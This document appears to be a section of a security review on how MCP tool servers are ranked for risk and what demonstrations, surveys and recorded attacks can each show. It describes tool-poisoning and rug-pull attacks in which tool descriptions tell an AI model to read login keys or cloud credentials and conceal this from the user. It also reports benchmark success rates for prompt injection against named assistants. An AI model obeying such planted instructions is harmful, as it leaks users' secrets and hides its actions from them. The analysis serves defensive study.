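| Number of users | How many people would an attack affect? | Stars and downloads, which are weak substitutes |
| Attacker's effort | How much time, skill and luck does an attack take? | Mostly assumptions |

A risk score built from survey data tends to reflect capability and access, because data on the other factors is hard to get. As a result, the score can rank the wrong server as the riskiest.

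Missing information also distorts a ranking if the scorer treats it as a sign of safety. Schipper withholds good grades from servers whose code his scanner hasn't read. He found 101 servers with bad grades and unread code, and reading that code could only make their grades worse. He also lists 20,417 grades as stale, so even a well-designed ranking needs frequent updates.

### Scores that count capabilities

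Beek ranked servers by the "density and type of exposed capabilities" but gave no formula, and "density" could mean two things. If it means the share of a server's tools that are dangerous, a developer can improve the server's rank by adding harmless tools. If it means the number of dangerous tools, large servers will rank worst almost automatically.

The second problem is clear in *The State of MCP Security* (2026), a survey by PolicyLayer, which sells a gateway for controlling tool calls. PolicyLayer gives each tool a weight from 0 (read-only) to 1 (able to destroy data and move money). A server's score is the sum of its tools' weights.

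PolicyLayer's top ten includes servers with few or no destructive tools, which contradicts its claim that a server ranks highly only if it has many tools and those tools tend to be destructive. Pentester-MCP ranks fifth with 337 tools, none of them in the destructive class. NodeBench ranks seventh because it has 824 tools, of which only 12 are destructive. Its average weight per tool is 0.19 (its score of 152.55 divided by 824), which is below the average for every source of servers in the survey.

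The median server in the survey has seven tools. If all seven had the maximum weight, the server would score 7, less than a twentieth of NodeBench's score. Ranking servers by this score helps find those with too many tools for anyone to review, but it would put a small server that can empty a bank account far down the list.

Padilla gives each live server a priority score from 0 to 100 while searching for servers, before testing any. The score depends on words in the tools' names and descriptions, the features the server declares, and whether it accepts anonymous callers. Including access is an improvement because an open shell tool is much more urgent than a protected one. But the paper doesn't give the weights, so readers can't tell why one server scores 70 and another 90.

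The priority score is also separate from the two ratings that Padilla's testing program gives each finding, which are the confidence score described earlier and a suggested severity rating. A tester can be certain of a trivial flaw or unsure about a disastrous one, so combining the two ratings into one number would hide useful information.

Stein's occupational scores, described earlier, come closest to measuring what is at stake. They work for broad comparisons, such as between finance and software testing, but less well for ranking servers, because a tool for a high-stakes occupation may do a low-stakes job. Stein found that medical tools, for example, help with image processing but don't authorise prescriptions. Stein also calls the scale's absolute values "meaningless and imprecise".

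### Scores that count weaknesses

Kraishan scores a server by adding up weights for the classes of weakness that a scanner reports on it. A high-severity class adds 5, a medium one 3 and a low one 1. Each class counts once, so fifty alerts for network exposure add no more than a single alert would. A server with two medium classes scores 6 and ranks above a server with one high class.

The score is simple and anyone can recalculate it, but it barely separates the servers. Of the 14,353 that Kraishan scanned, 84.8% had no alerts and score zero, and another 13.3% had alerts in exactly one class. At least 1,300 servers must therefore tie at 5, and a team with time to review only ten would need another way to choose among them.

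The weights also don't account for how often each kind of alert is wrong. Multiplying each weight by the share of alerts that Kraishan found to be correct gives 0.83 for command injection and 0.93 for dependencies with no fixed version. An unchecked "high" alert then counts for slightly less than an unchecked "low" one.

*MCP-in-SoS* uses a more elaborate method on 222 popular servers written in Python. It takes its numbers from two public catalogues, one of software weaknesses (CWE) and one of attack patterns (CAPEC), and multiplies them:

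- Likelihood is the catalogues' rating of how likely an attack is, times their rating of how likely the weakness is to be exploitable, times the number of stages at which developers can introduce the weakness.
- Impact is the typical severity of the attack, times the number of consequences listed for the weakness.
- Risk is likelihood times impact.

Scoring weaknesses by counting catalogue entries gives a faulty permission check 75.0 and a missing login 25.0, although a missing login is usually much easier to exploit. The weakness closest to prompt injection scores only 5.0. The researchers acknowledge that this score may miss much of the danger, because the harm depends on what the server can reach.

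They then combine the weaknesses on each server, take the logarithm of the result, and stretch the scale so that the lowest server scores 0 and the highest 100. Servers above 60 are "High" and those above 80 "Very High". By this measure, 66% of the 191 servers with any weakness are in the top two bands. But if every server's risk fell by half, each logarithm would fall by the same amount and all the servers would stay in the same bands. The bands can therefore help someone choose between these servers, but they can't show whether the servers are dangerous in absolute terms.

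### CVSS, EPSS and a score for AI agents

Security teams already rank ordinary software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10 based on how hard the flaw is to exploit, what access the attacker needs, and how much damage could follow. CVSS doesn't predict whether anyone will exploit the flaw. SANS, a security training organisation, points out that a flaw rated 9.8 in obscure software that attackers ignore is less dangerous in practice than one rated 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using.

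The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days (GitHub, 2024). Ranking flaws by severity alone leaves too much work. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, a company that fixes every flaw with a CVSS severity score of 7 or more may have to act on over half of all published vulnerabilities.

EPSS only covers flaws in the public CVE catalogue. A shell tool that works as intended has no CVE entry, so it has no EPSS score, no matter how many strangers can call it. EPSS also scores flaws rather than installations, so a flaw in a server gets the same score whether a company runs that server on a test machine or alongside its payroll system.

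OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has developed a score for AI agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. It starts from a CVSS score and raises it according to how the agent works:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

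The factor total comes from ten features of the agent, such as whether it can act without approval, how powerful its tools are, and whether it keeps memories between sessions. Each feature scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has published a working demonstration, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection.

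Suppose a flaw has a CVSS score of 4.0, the agent's factor total is 8, a working demonstration exists, and protection is weak. The uplift is 6 × 0.8 × 0.97, or about 4.7, which gives a final score of 8.7. The flaw moves from medium to high severity because of what the agent can do. When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises limiting the agent's tools or autonomy instead of concentrating on the software flaw.

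AIVSS accounts for capability more directly than CVSS does, but its score depends heavily on the assessor's opinion of the protection. Rating the protection "strong" multiplies the score by 0.67, which caps it at 6.7 and rules out a high or critical score. OWASP calls the 0.67 factor provisional and plans to adjust it using results from real deployments.

Two teams could give the same agent very different scores if they disagree about whether its protection is strong. OWASP warns against averaging scores or treating a 9.7 as worse than a 9.4, since both are critical.

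AIVSS requires version 4.0 of CVSS, which separates harm to the faulty system from harm to the systems connected to it. That suits tool servers, where the real target is often a connected database. Padilla rated findings with version 3.1, so someone would have to rescore them before using them in AIVSS.

### Three servers in three orders

Consider three invented servers:

- A documentation search has 50,000 users. Anyone can call it, and it only returns pages that are already public.
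- A shell server has 2,000 installs, one per person. It runs any command, but only on the user's own machine and over stdio.
- A customer database belongs to one company. Its lookup tool has no login and returns the contact details of 5,000 customers.

The damage scores from the support server in the first section are enough to measure capability alone. Searching documents scores 1, looking up customers scores 4 and running commands scores 5.

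Suppose a scanner using Kraishan's classes reports network exposure on the two open servers, the documentation search and the customer database. It also reports a dependency with no fixed version on the documentation search and the shell server. Summing the weights gives the documentation search a score of 6, the customer database 5 and the shell server 1.

The last method divides damage by effort and multiplies the result by reach, the number of people an attack could harm. These scores are also invented:

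| Server | Damage per person | Effort | Reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation search | 0.01 | 1 | 50,000 | 500 |
| Shell server | 100 | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Customer database | 10 | 1 | 5,000 | 50,000 |

The effort for the shell server is high because an attacker has to plant text where the users' assistants will read it, and then hope that the models obey. Here are the three rankings together:

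| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | Shell server | Customer database | Documentation search |
| Summed weights | Documentation search | Customer database | Shell server |
| Damage, effort and reach | Customer database | Shell server | Documentation search |

Each method puts a different server first. Ranking by capability alone puts the shell server first because it leaves out access. Summing the weights puts the documentation search server first because open access adds 5 points whether a server holds public manuals or private records. If the scanner also wrongly flagged the shell tool as command injection, the shell server would gain 5 points and tie for first.

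The last method gives the most sensible answer but needs the most guesswork. Counting the customer database's reach as one company instead of 5,000 customers would reduce its result to 10 and put it last. If an attacker had to trick each of the 2,000 shell users separately, the effort would grow with the number of victims, and the shell server's result would be 1, well below that of the documentation search.

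The result also depends on which attack the scorer considers. The documentation search is nearly harmless if a stranger uses it normally. But someone who took over its publisher's account could send planted text to 50,000 people's assistants. With a damage score of 10 and an effort score of 100, that attack would score 5,000 and put the documentation search ahead of the shell server. A team should therefore score the main attacks on each server separately and rank the server by its highest score.

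### Stars and other shortcuts

Few users can do this much analysis before installing a server, so they may look at its GitHub stars instead. Kraishan found almost no connection between a server's stars and its number of alerts. The rank correlation was 0.008, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two orders match exactly.

Kraishan also divided the servers into ten equal groups by popularity. High-severity alerts were most common in the second-lowest group, at 18.6%, and least common in the top group, at 7.5%. Kraishan suggests that servers in the second-lowest group may be visible enough to attract users but not reviewers.

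That explanation can't be right, because about half of the servers have no stars. These unstarred servers fill the bottom four groups and nearly all of the fifth, so the second-lowest group is no more popular than the ones on either side of it. The peak must come from how the analysis ordered servers with equal numbers of stars. Many similar servers from one publisher may have ended up side by side. This ordering doesn't affect the low figure for the top group.

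The benefit of having more stars is clearer in a model that also accounts for code size and age. With each increase in stars by a factor of about 2.7, a server's odds of a high-severity alert fall by 22% (odds ratio 0.78). These reductions multiply, so a server with 1,000 stars has about a fifth of the odds of an otherwise identical server with none.

Popular servers tend to have more code, though, and the odds rise by 94% each time the number of files is multiplied by about 2.7. Under this model, a server with 1,000 stars and 39 scanned files has the same odds as a server of the same age with no stars and 2 files.

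The full model uses stars, code size, age, recent maintenance, archived status and whether the project has a licence. Its pseudo-R², which measures how much better it fits than a model that gives every server the same odds, is only 0.050. People often read this loosely as explaining 5% of the variation. Recent maintenance and a licence made no reliable difference, although both look reassuring on a project's page.

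Silent changes to a registry entry are a better warning sign, because servers with one had nearly three times the odds of a high-severity alert. Kraishan doesn't give the underlying percentages, but the published statistics imply that about 22% of servers with a silent change had such an alert, compared with about 9% of the rest. This estimate assumes that silent changes were as common among the scanned servers as among all servers with several versions.

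On those figures, a team that reviewed only the 41% of servers with a silent change would do better than choosing at random, finding about 63% of the servers with serious alerts. It would still miss more than a third of them, and most of the servers it reviewed would have no serious alert.

Kraishan also didn't adjust this comparison for server age or code size, and older servers have had more time to change their entries and to accumulate alerts.

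### A few servers hold many of the destructive tools

PolicyLayer's survey also found that destructive tools, such as those that delete records or remove cloud resources, are unevenly distributed across servers. Of 32,820 servers, 23,608 (71.9%) have none, while 921 (2.8%) hold 40.3% of all destructive tools and 92 (0.3%) hold 11.3%.

A registry with a small review team could use this. By checking 921 servers, it would cover two fifths of the destructive tools.

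Covering two fifths of the tools doesn't necessarily cover two fifths of the risk, because another 8,291 servers have at least one destructive tool, and one is enough to delete a database. The top-ranked server, which manages a type of firewall, has 177 destructive tools. Many of these probably remove different kinds of settings from the same firewall, so the server is unlikely to be 177 times as dangerous as one with a single `delete_database` tool.

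The counts also depend on a classifier that relies mainly on verbs in the tools' names. PolicyLayer describes 76.1% of its classifications as high-confidence and only 0.3% as verified. Its analysis of the payment company Stripe's server classifies `high_refund_ratio` as a tool that moves money, though it sounds more like a report.

PolicyLayer doesn't combine these figures with the number of people who use each server. A widely installed server with one destructive tool could pose more risk than a rarely used server with a hundred. Including usage would probably change the ranking a lot, because 13 servers account for most of the npm downloads in Stein's data.

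### When AI makes attacks cheaper

Most of these scores leave out the attacker's effort or treat it as fixed. Both choices are becoming harder to justify, because AI can now do much of the skilled work of finding a flaw and writing an attack.

In two of the 2026 studies described earlier, Sun and colleagues and Zha and colleagues used language models to help write attacks on MCP servers, and many of the attacks worked. Both teams ran them on local copies of the servers, so the results don't show how much time or money a criminal would save by using a language model against a live target.

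Automation also helps when a language model isn't choosing each step. Padilla, working alone with a purpose-built scanner, filed an average of more than one security advisory per working day, counting the time spent on manual checks.

If attacking every server took half as much effort, every damage-to-effort ratio would double and the ranking would stay the same. The ranking can change when effort falls by a larger proportion for some servers than for others.

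In the three-server example, the customer database already has the lowest effort score because a stranger only has to send a request, so AI can't save an attacker much effort there. The shell server's score could fall the most, and the server would rank first if that score dropped from 100 to below 4.

Whether that could happen depends on which part of the attack takes the most effort. AI can write the planted text and try many versions of it, but the attacker still has to get it to the right assistants, and the models reading it may refuse to follow it. If delivering the text and overcoming refusals take most of the effort, making it easier to write won't move the shell server to the top of the ranking.

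Obscure servers may lose more of their protection as AI makes attacks cheaper. An attacker who expects to gain $10 from a little-known server has no financial reason to do $100 worth of work to break in. If AI reduces the cost to $1, the attack becomes profitable, and the attacker can repeat it on thousands of similar servers. Ranking servers at the bottom because they have few users would then miss a growing share of the targets.

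OWASP has already included part of this change in its score. It argues that a published demonstration differs little in practice from a real attack, because many attacks on agents are plain text and AI can turn a description of a flaw into a working exploit. It therefore sets the threat multiplier for a published demonstration at 0.97, almost the same as for a flaw already under attack. OWASP gives no measurements to support this argument.

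The multiplier of 0.5 for flaws with no known exploit fits less well with that argument. In the earlier example, it would reduce the score from 8.7 to 6.4 and the rating from high to medium. If AI can find unreported flaws cheaply, the absence of a public exploit is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. The flaws that Sun and colleagues reproduced had no known exploit.

### Checking a ranking against later attacks

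A good risk ranking puts the flaws or servers that attackers go on to use near the top. Empirical Security, which builds the EPSS model, tests this by comparing the model's rankings with records of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.025. On data from May 2026, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5, scheduled for release that June, scored 0.633.

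EPSS can be tested this way because there are many attacks to learn from. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence that about 12,000 vulnerabilities are exploited every month. Kraishan, Padilla and PolicyLayer don't compare their scores with later attacks.

To run a similar test for MCP, researchers would save every server's score on a fixed date, record which servers attackers used over the following six months, and count how many of those had scored in the top tenth. A ranking no better than chance would put about 10% of them there.

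Even then, the results could be misleading. If owners saw the ranking and fixed the worst servers, few of those servers would suffer attacks, and a useful ranking would look like a bad one. Attacks on large companies' servers are also more likely to become public, which would favour any score that gives weight to popularity.

Padilla already has the data for a smaller test. Every confirmed server has a priority score from before the security tests, and those tests led to advisories for some of them. If the servers with advisories had higher scores than the rest, the score would at least help researchers decide where to look for flaws.

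## What demonstrations, surveys and recorded attacks can each show

In *MCPSECBENCH*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave three AI applications a poisoned tool description, and the attack worked in all 45 attempts. Kraishan looked for poisoned descriptions in the code of 14,353 public servers and found none. Both results can be true because Yang and colleagues wrote the poisoned description themselves. But a security team would put tool poisoning near the top of its list if it read only Yang and colleagues, and would spend its time on missing logins if it read only Kraishan.

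### The argument for surveys

Kraishan thinks that demonstrations have dominated the discussion of MCP security, and Rapid7's version of Beek's survey complains of "carefully engineered demos". Their argument for surveys has four premises:

1. A demonstration proves that an attack is possible.
2. The people who stage it choose the target, its permissions and the attacker's input.
3. Its success rate therefore gives no information about how common those conditions are.
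4. Anyone deciding what to fix first needs to know how common they are.

The study by Yang and colleagues is a good example of what the argument is about. They built MCPSecBench, a set of 17 attacks with everything needed to run them, including five MCP servers and a client with a known flaw. They tried each attack 15 times on Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, on OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and on the code editor Cursor with its default settings. An attempt succeeded if it broke one of the security rules that the researchers had defined for MCP. These are the success rates for six of the attacks, with no added defences:

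| Attack | Claude Desktop | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man-in-the-middle | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tool poisoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rug pull | 93% | 73% | 93% |
| Sandbox escape | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt injection in the user's prompt | 0% | 27% | 100% |
| Indirect prompt injection, in content from a server | 33% | 0% | 27% |

In a man-in-the-middle attack, someone between the client and the server reads or changes their messages. The attack worked every time in a test where the researchers were already in that position, so the 100% success rate doesn't show how often a real attacker could get there. The attack on the flawed client also worked every time, but this doesn't show how many people still use that client.

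Averages across attacks are even less informative. Claude Desktop's 33.3% average for client-side attacks comes from two attacks that never worked and one that always did. Testing a fourth attack that never worked would have lowered the average to 25% without making anyone safer.

Some of the low rates are misleading too. Indirect prompt injection never succeeded on OpenAI's platform, but this 0% rate is poor evidence that GPT-4.1 resists the attack, because the platform never refused it either. The only other outcome in the scoring rules is a technical error, such as a missing file. Across the three applications, the 45 attempts at this attack produced 9 successes, 2 refusals and 34 results that were neither. The model may have ignored the planted text in some of the 34, but the published rates don't separate these cases from errors.

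### What a success rate is good for

These rates give no information about how common the conditions are, as the argument claims. But they measure something that surveys can't, which is how often an attack works once the conditions are in place. An estimate of the danger needs both numbers:

share of systems compromised = share with the right conditions × success rate under those conditions

Suppose one attack always works but needs a setup that only 1% of companies have, while another works one time in ten but needs a setup that half of companies have. An attacker who tried each attack once on every company would break into 1% of them with the first and 5% with the second. If the second attack worked only one time in a hundred, that 5% would fall to 0.5%, and the first attack would be more dangerous. Comparing the two therefore requires both a demonstration, to measure how often each attack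 works, and a survey, to measure how many companies have the setup it needs.

Staged attacks are also the best way to compare defences, because researchers can repeat an attack and change only the defence. Yang and colleagues found that the defence Firewalled-Agentic-Networks cut the success rate of prompt injection on Cursor from 100% to 0%. Tool poisoning, which that defence doesn't cover, still worked every time on all three applications. Without defences, an average round of testing cost between $0.11 and $0.41, so researchers can afford to repeat the tests when new models come out. They will need to, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models than the ones tested.

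Rates based on a small number of runs can look more precise than they are. Li and Gao staged tool poisoning on four host applications and ran each test five times. In their example, the description of a tool for adding two numbers contains instructions for the model to first read the user's private login key and pass it to the tool as a "sidenote".

The results depended heavily on the model. On the code editor Windsurf, poisoned descriptions led GPT-4o to misuse the editor's built-in tools in one of five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 to do so in all five. Gemini 2.5 Pro could identify the instructions as abnormal but followed them anyway. Li and Gao present these runs as proof that the attacks are feasible and make no claim about success rates beyond that. This is sensible because an attack that works 70% of the time would succeed in all five runs about one time in six.

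Some demonstrations test a popular product as its users receive it, so the researchers don't choose all the conditions. Li and Gao connected Cursor to two servers that each had a tool called `send_email`. Cursor ran the one listed first, whichever one the model picked, so an email could go out through the wrong server. The researchers chose the servers, but the fault was in Cursor, so other users of that version presumably had it too. A survey would only need to count the users with two tools of the same name to estimate how many were at risk. Cursor acknowledged the behaviour and classified it as a functional issue.

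### When a rare weakness matters

The case for demonstrations is that attackers look for the weakest system rather than the average one. Only about 90 of the services Censys counted had tools named as plainly as `run_command`, but an attacker who ran the same scan would find all 90, so their rarity doesn't protect their owners.

This argument works best for the direct route, where an attacker can see what a server offers. An attacker who plants text for an AI model to read usually can't see which assistants have the right tools, and has to put the text where many of them will find it. The number of victims then depends on how common the vulnerable setup is, which a survey of installed tools would measure. A low success rate is less of an obstacle because the attacker can keep trying. Text that works one time in ten has an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 independent attempts.

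Surveys also depend on demonstrations, because researchers can't count a kind of attack before someone has described it. Kraishan cites a demonstration by Invariant Labs and uses patterns for tool poisoning that include the emphasis tags found in published attacks. A survey built this way can miss any attack that differs from the published examples.

Surveys based on public lists also miss some of the most valuable systems, such as a bank's internal servers. The bank would learn little about those servers from a demonstration on a server that researchers built. It can instead stage the attack on its own systems, which don't need to be typical because they are the ones it wants to know about.

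One flaw in a widely used program can also outweigh thousands of flaws in obscure ones. According to *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, MCP's official TypeScript development kit came with DNS rebinding protection turned off until version 1.24.0. A scan of each server's own code could miss this flaw because it was in the kit, and a list of vulnerabilities would count it only once, although many projects rely on the kit. A survey could account for this by weighting each flaw by the number of people exposed instead of counting every flaw equally.

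Some priorities don't depend on how common a problem is. A developer who learns of a serious flaw in their own server should fix it without waiting for a survey. Anthropic did this in version 2025.12.17 of its official server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code, by fixing a critical command injection flaw.

How often a problem occurs matters more when someone has to choose which kind of problem to address. Kraishan, for example, argues that the easiest way to reduce risk across MCP is to give development frameworks safer defaults, because exposed servers are common, unlike openly poisoned descriptions.

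That reasoning assumes the future will resemble the present, which is safer to assume about developers' mistakes than about deliberate attacks. The number of open servers would not change much unless thousands of developers changed their habits, but a single attacker could publish dozens of poisoned servers in an evening.

### Four counts of tool poisoning

Published counts of tool poisoning range from no servers at all to more than one in ten. Kraishan's is the lowest and Padilla's is the highest. Li and Gao's count falls in between, as does one from Island's *Your AI Can Be Given Secret Instructions in Plain English* (2026), a study by a company that sells a secure web browser:

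| Source | Population | What counts | Found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 14,353 registry servers, August 2026 | overt instructions in tool descriptions | 0 | 0% |
| Li and Gao | 31,058 servers in four directories, mid-2025 | suspicious phrases or attention-seeking labels in descriptions | 18 | 0.06% |
| Island | 33,563 published server builds, July 2026 | planted instructions, manipulative descriptions or deceptive output | about 1,100 | 3.3% |
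| Padilla | 414 live servers, July 2026 | suspicious descriptions, fake tools or changing tool lists | 47 | 11.4% |

Kraishan gives an upper bound of 0.03%, or about four servers, but this is too low. The scanner looks for poisoning only in tool descriptions it can extract from the code, and it extracted them from just 4,238 of 13,051 repositories. Counting only those repositories raises the upper bound to about 0.09%. The scanner also skipped 10,004 test, demonstration and sample-data files, which could include researchers' example attacks. Kraishan acknowledges that the scanner would miss instructions in disguised wording.

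Li and Gao searched for similar text and found 18 servers. Six were on the directory mcp.so, and a manual check showed that four of those were proofs of concept, published to illustrate the attack. The other two contain instructions for the model to use another tool by name. One of them, an email tool, includes an instruction to mark each message as handled afterwards. On a host that confuses tools with the same name, the model could call the wrong one. Li and Gao treat this as an unintended risk, so they found no deliberate attack on users in that directory. The total of 18 may include duplicates, since the directories often list the same repositories.

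Island's definition is much broader. It includes output that hides or rewrites text on the user's screen, which 0.8% of servers produce, and descriptions that seem manipulative rather than merely persuasive. Island advises treating the 3.3% as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Its main example is a marketing server with a tool description that tells the model to keep a log of its exchanges with the user. The description adds, "Do NOT mention the log. Completely invisible." The log stays in a file on the user's machine, and the tool doesn't send it anywhere. The user never asked for this hidden instruction, but there is no sign of theft, so whether it counts as poisoning depends on the definition.

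Many of Padilla's 47 servers may have honest descriptions. Padilla's scanner does not report a suspicious phrase on its own, because the phrase scores too low. If the published count follows that rule, all 47 findings depend on how the servers behaved.

Both behavioural tests that Padilla describes for this category could flag harmless servers. In one, the scanner hides a fake tool definition in its input and checks whether the text appears in any later reply. A search tool that repeats the user's query would fail this test. In the other, the scanner lists the tools twice and flags any change that the server didn't announce. A server that adds tools after a user logs in could fail if its developer forgot to include the announcement. Padilla hasn't measured how often these tests are wrong, and none of the three cases described in detail involves a poisoned description.

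Each of the four counts could therefore be accurate under its own definition. Deliberate poisoning in openly worded descriptions probably affects fewer than one listed server in a thousand. But this estimate doesn't cover subtle wording or descriptions that change after the survey.

Judging whether a developer meant harm is harder still. VirusTotal's *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025) describes using a language model to look for signs of malice. The model flagged 1,408 repositories, or 7.9%. Manual checks of some of them found researchers' demonstrations and tiny practice projects with no basic security. The model had often treated very unsafe code as evidence of intent.

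### Attacks that people have recorded

Some servers have turned malicious after people began to trust them. In 2025 somebody published a package called postmark-mcp, which posed as a tool from the email company Postmark. According to Island, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 looked clean, but version 1.0.16 secretly copied every email to the attacker. A survey the day before that update would have counted the package as safe. Researchers estimated that the package could have forwarded 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but they projected this from the number of installations rather than counting stolen messages.

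A much larger campaign used MCP only as bait. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) reports about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, of which more than 800 posed as agent skills or MCP servers. One was presented as a way to connect AI assistants to Databricks, a data-analysis service. Its Windows download contained no MCP server, only a small launcher, a script interpreter, and a malicious script disguised as a text file. Malware of this kind installs a program that steals passwords and active login sessions.

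A survey could easily miss this campaign even if its list included the repositories. Researchers often discard projects that don't contain a working server, and that step could remove the malware along with the broken code. The fake skills and servers appeared more than 600 times in public directories, including some that surveys use as sources.

Island also measured over 14 million downloads across the campaign's roughly 200 repositories, most of which were unrelated to MCP. Bots and security scanners download files too, so the total isn't a count of infected machines.

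Island also ran staged tests in which it asked AI assistants to find tools without giving them any links. Gemini and ChatGPT both recommended a malicious "Walmart" server. Claude Code passed on a malicious project's installation instructions in one run, but in others it noticed the suspicious files and refused to recommend the project. The campaign proves that attackers were using this lure, and the tests show that it can deceive an assistant. Island doesn't report how many runs it made, so a success rate can't be calculated.

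*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a report by the security company Pillar Security, documents an attempt to use tool poisoning against real projects. The server used in the attempt has two harmless-looking tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. After a client has made three tool calls, the server returns new descriptions that tell the model to look for login keys and cloud credentials and hide this from the user. Invariant Labs had demonstrated a similar delayed change sixteen months earlier, in April 2025.

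On 10 August 2026, one GitHub account proposed 23 changes to other people's projects within 74 minutes. Seventeen would have added the server to a project's MCP configuration. When Fogel checked, 19 were closed, four were open, and no project had accepted any through GitHub's usual process. Fogel names no victims, so this is evidence of an attempted theft but not of a successful one.

The delay would defeat many brief tests. Padilla's check for changing tool lists, for example, waits 30 seconds or calls one tool between retrieving the first list and the second, so it wouldn't reach the third call by itself. A scan of the source code would be more likely to find the malicious text, because the account had published it in the code.

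There is also evidence that people are searching for MCP servers. Santander Pelaez (2026), in *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, examined two weeks of logs from a small web host that ran no MCP server. Requests from 49 internet addresses contained a correctly formed MCP handshake. Other requests were for the files where AI coding assistants store MCP settings and login details.

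The handshakes alone don't prove bad intent, because researchers and scanning companies such as Censys send them too. The requests for stored login details are much more suspicious. The 49 addresses could belong to one group or to dozens, and logs from one host can't show how much scanning other hosts receive.

Nothing on the host could answer the handshakes, so the logs don't show what the callers would have done next. A honeypot could offer fake tools and record whether callers only listed them or tried to run commands. But it would mostly attract attackers who scan widely, and careful ones might recognise it as a decoy.

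### Reported flaws are not recorded attacks

A public vulnerability record means that someone reported a flaw, whether or not an attacker ever used it, so it is not in itself evidence of an attack. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* analyses 24 confirmed MCP entries from the CVE catalogue, covering disclosures up to February 2026.

The entries are also a poor guide to which weaknesses are common. Command injection is the largest type, with 7 of the 24 entries (29%), but it was the rarest weakness in Kraishan's corrected figures. Unauthorised access accounts for two entries, although network exposure without a login was the most common weakness in those figures.

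The categories don't match exactly, but the reversal makes sense. Command injection is a bug in a specific program, so a researcher can report it and the developer can fix it. A missing login is often a choice by whoever runs a particular server, so it may never get a CVE entry.

The same selection affects the severity ratings. Of the 24 vulnerabilities, 21 (87.5%) are rated critical or high. MCP servers may have unusually serious flaws because many can reach files and databases, but researchers may also be less likely to report minor flaws. None of the 24 is classified as tool poisoning or prompt injection, which may only mean that the catalogue suits ordinary software bugs better than attacks through a model.

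### What the records miss

The postmark-mcp, AgentBaiting and Deadbugz attackers all left public evidence on GitHub or in a package registry, where security companies can find it. An attack through a model may leave much less evidence. If a planted sentence makes the support company's assistant look up customer records, the server logs an ordinary request with a valid login. The company might never notice the attack, and if it did, it might prefer not to tell anyone.

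A lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence of safety. If each attack had a 1% chance of becoming public, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of 300 attacks became public.

Records can also exaggerate the danger by describing a download as an infection, a scan as an attack or a rejected proposal as a break-in. Security companies wrote several of these accounts, and they sell protection against the threats they describe. Their evidence may still be right, but readers should distinguish what each company confirmed from what it estimated.

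Even a reliable list of incidents isn't enough to estimate the chance of an attack on a particular system. That estimate also requires the number of systems at risk and the share of attacks that become known, and none of these sources provides both. Reported attacks could rise because attackers are more active or because more people are looking for attacks.

### Matching claims to evidence

| Claim | Demonstration | Survey | Recorded attack |
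|---|---|---|---|
| The attack can work | Yes, for the versions and settings tested | Only if the researchers also reproduce it | Yes, if the evidence confirms that it succeeded |
| A defence reduces the attack's success | Yes, by repeating the attack with and without it | No, because protected systems may differ in other ways | Rarely, because several things usually change at once |
| The weakness is common | No, unless the test covers the default settings of a widely used product | Yes, within the population surveyed and allowing for scanner errors | No |
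| Attackers are trying to use it | No | No, although a survey may find malicious servers | Yes, if there is evidence of intent as well as contact |
| Somebody has suffered harm | No | No, although a survey may find exposed data | Yes, if logs or victims confirm it |
| Attacks are rare | No | No | Only if most attacks become known |
| A given system has a certain chance of attack this year | No | No | Only with the number of similar systems and nearly complete records |
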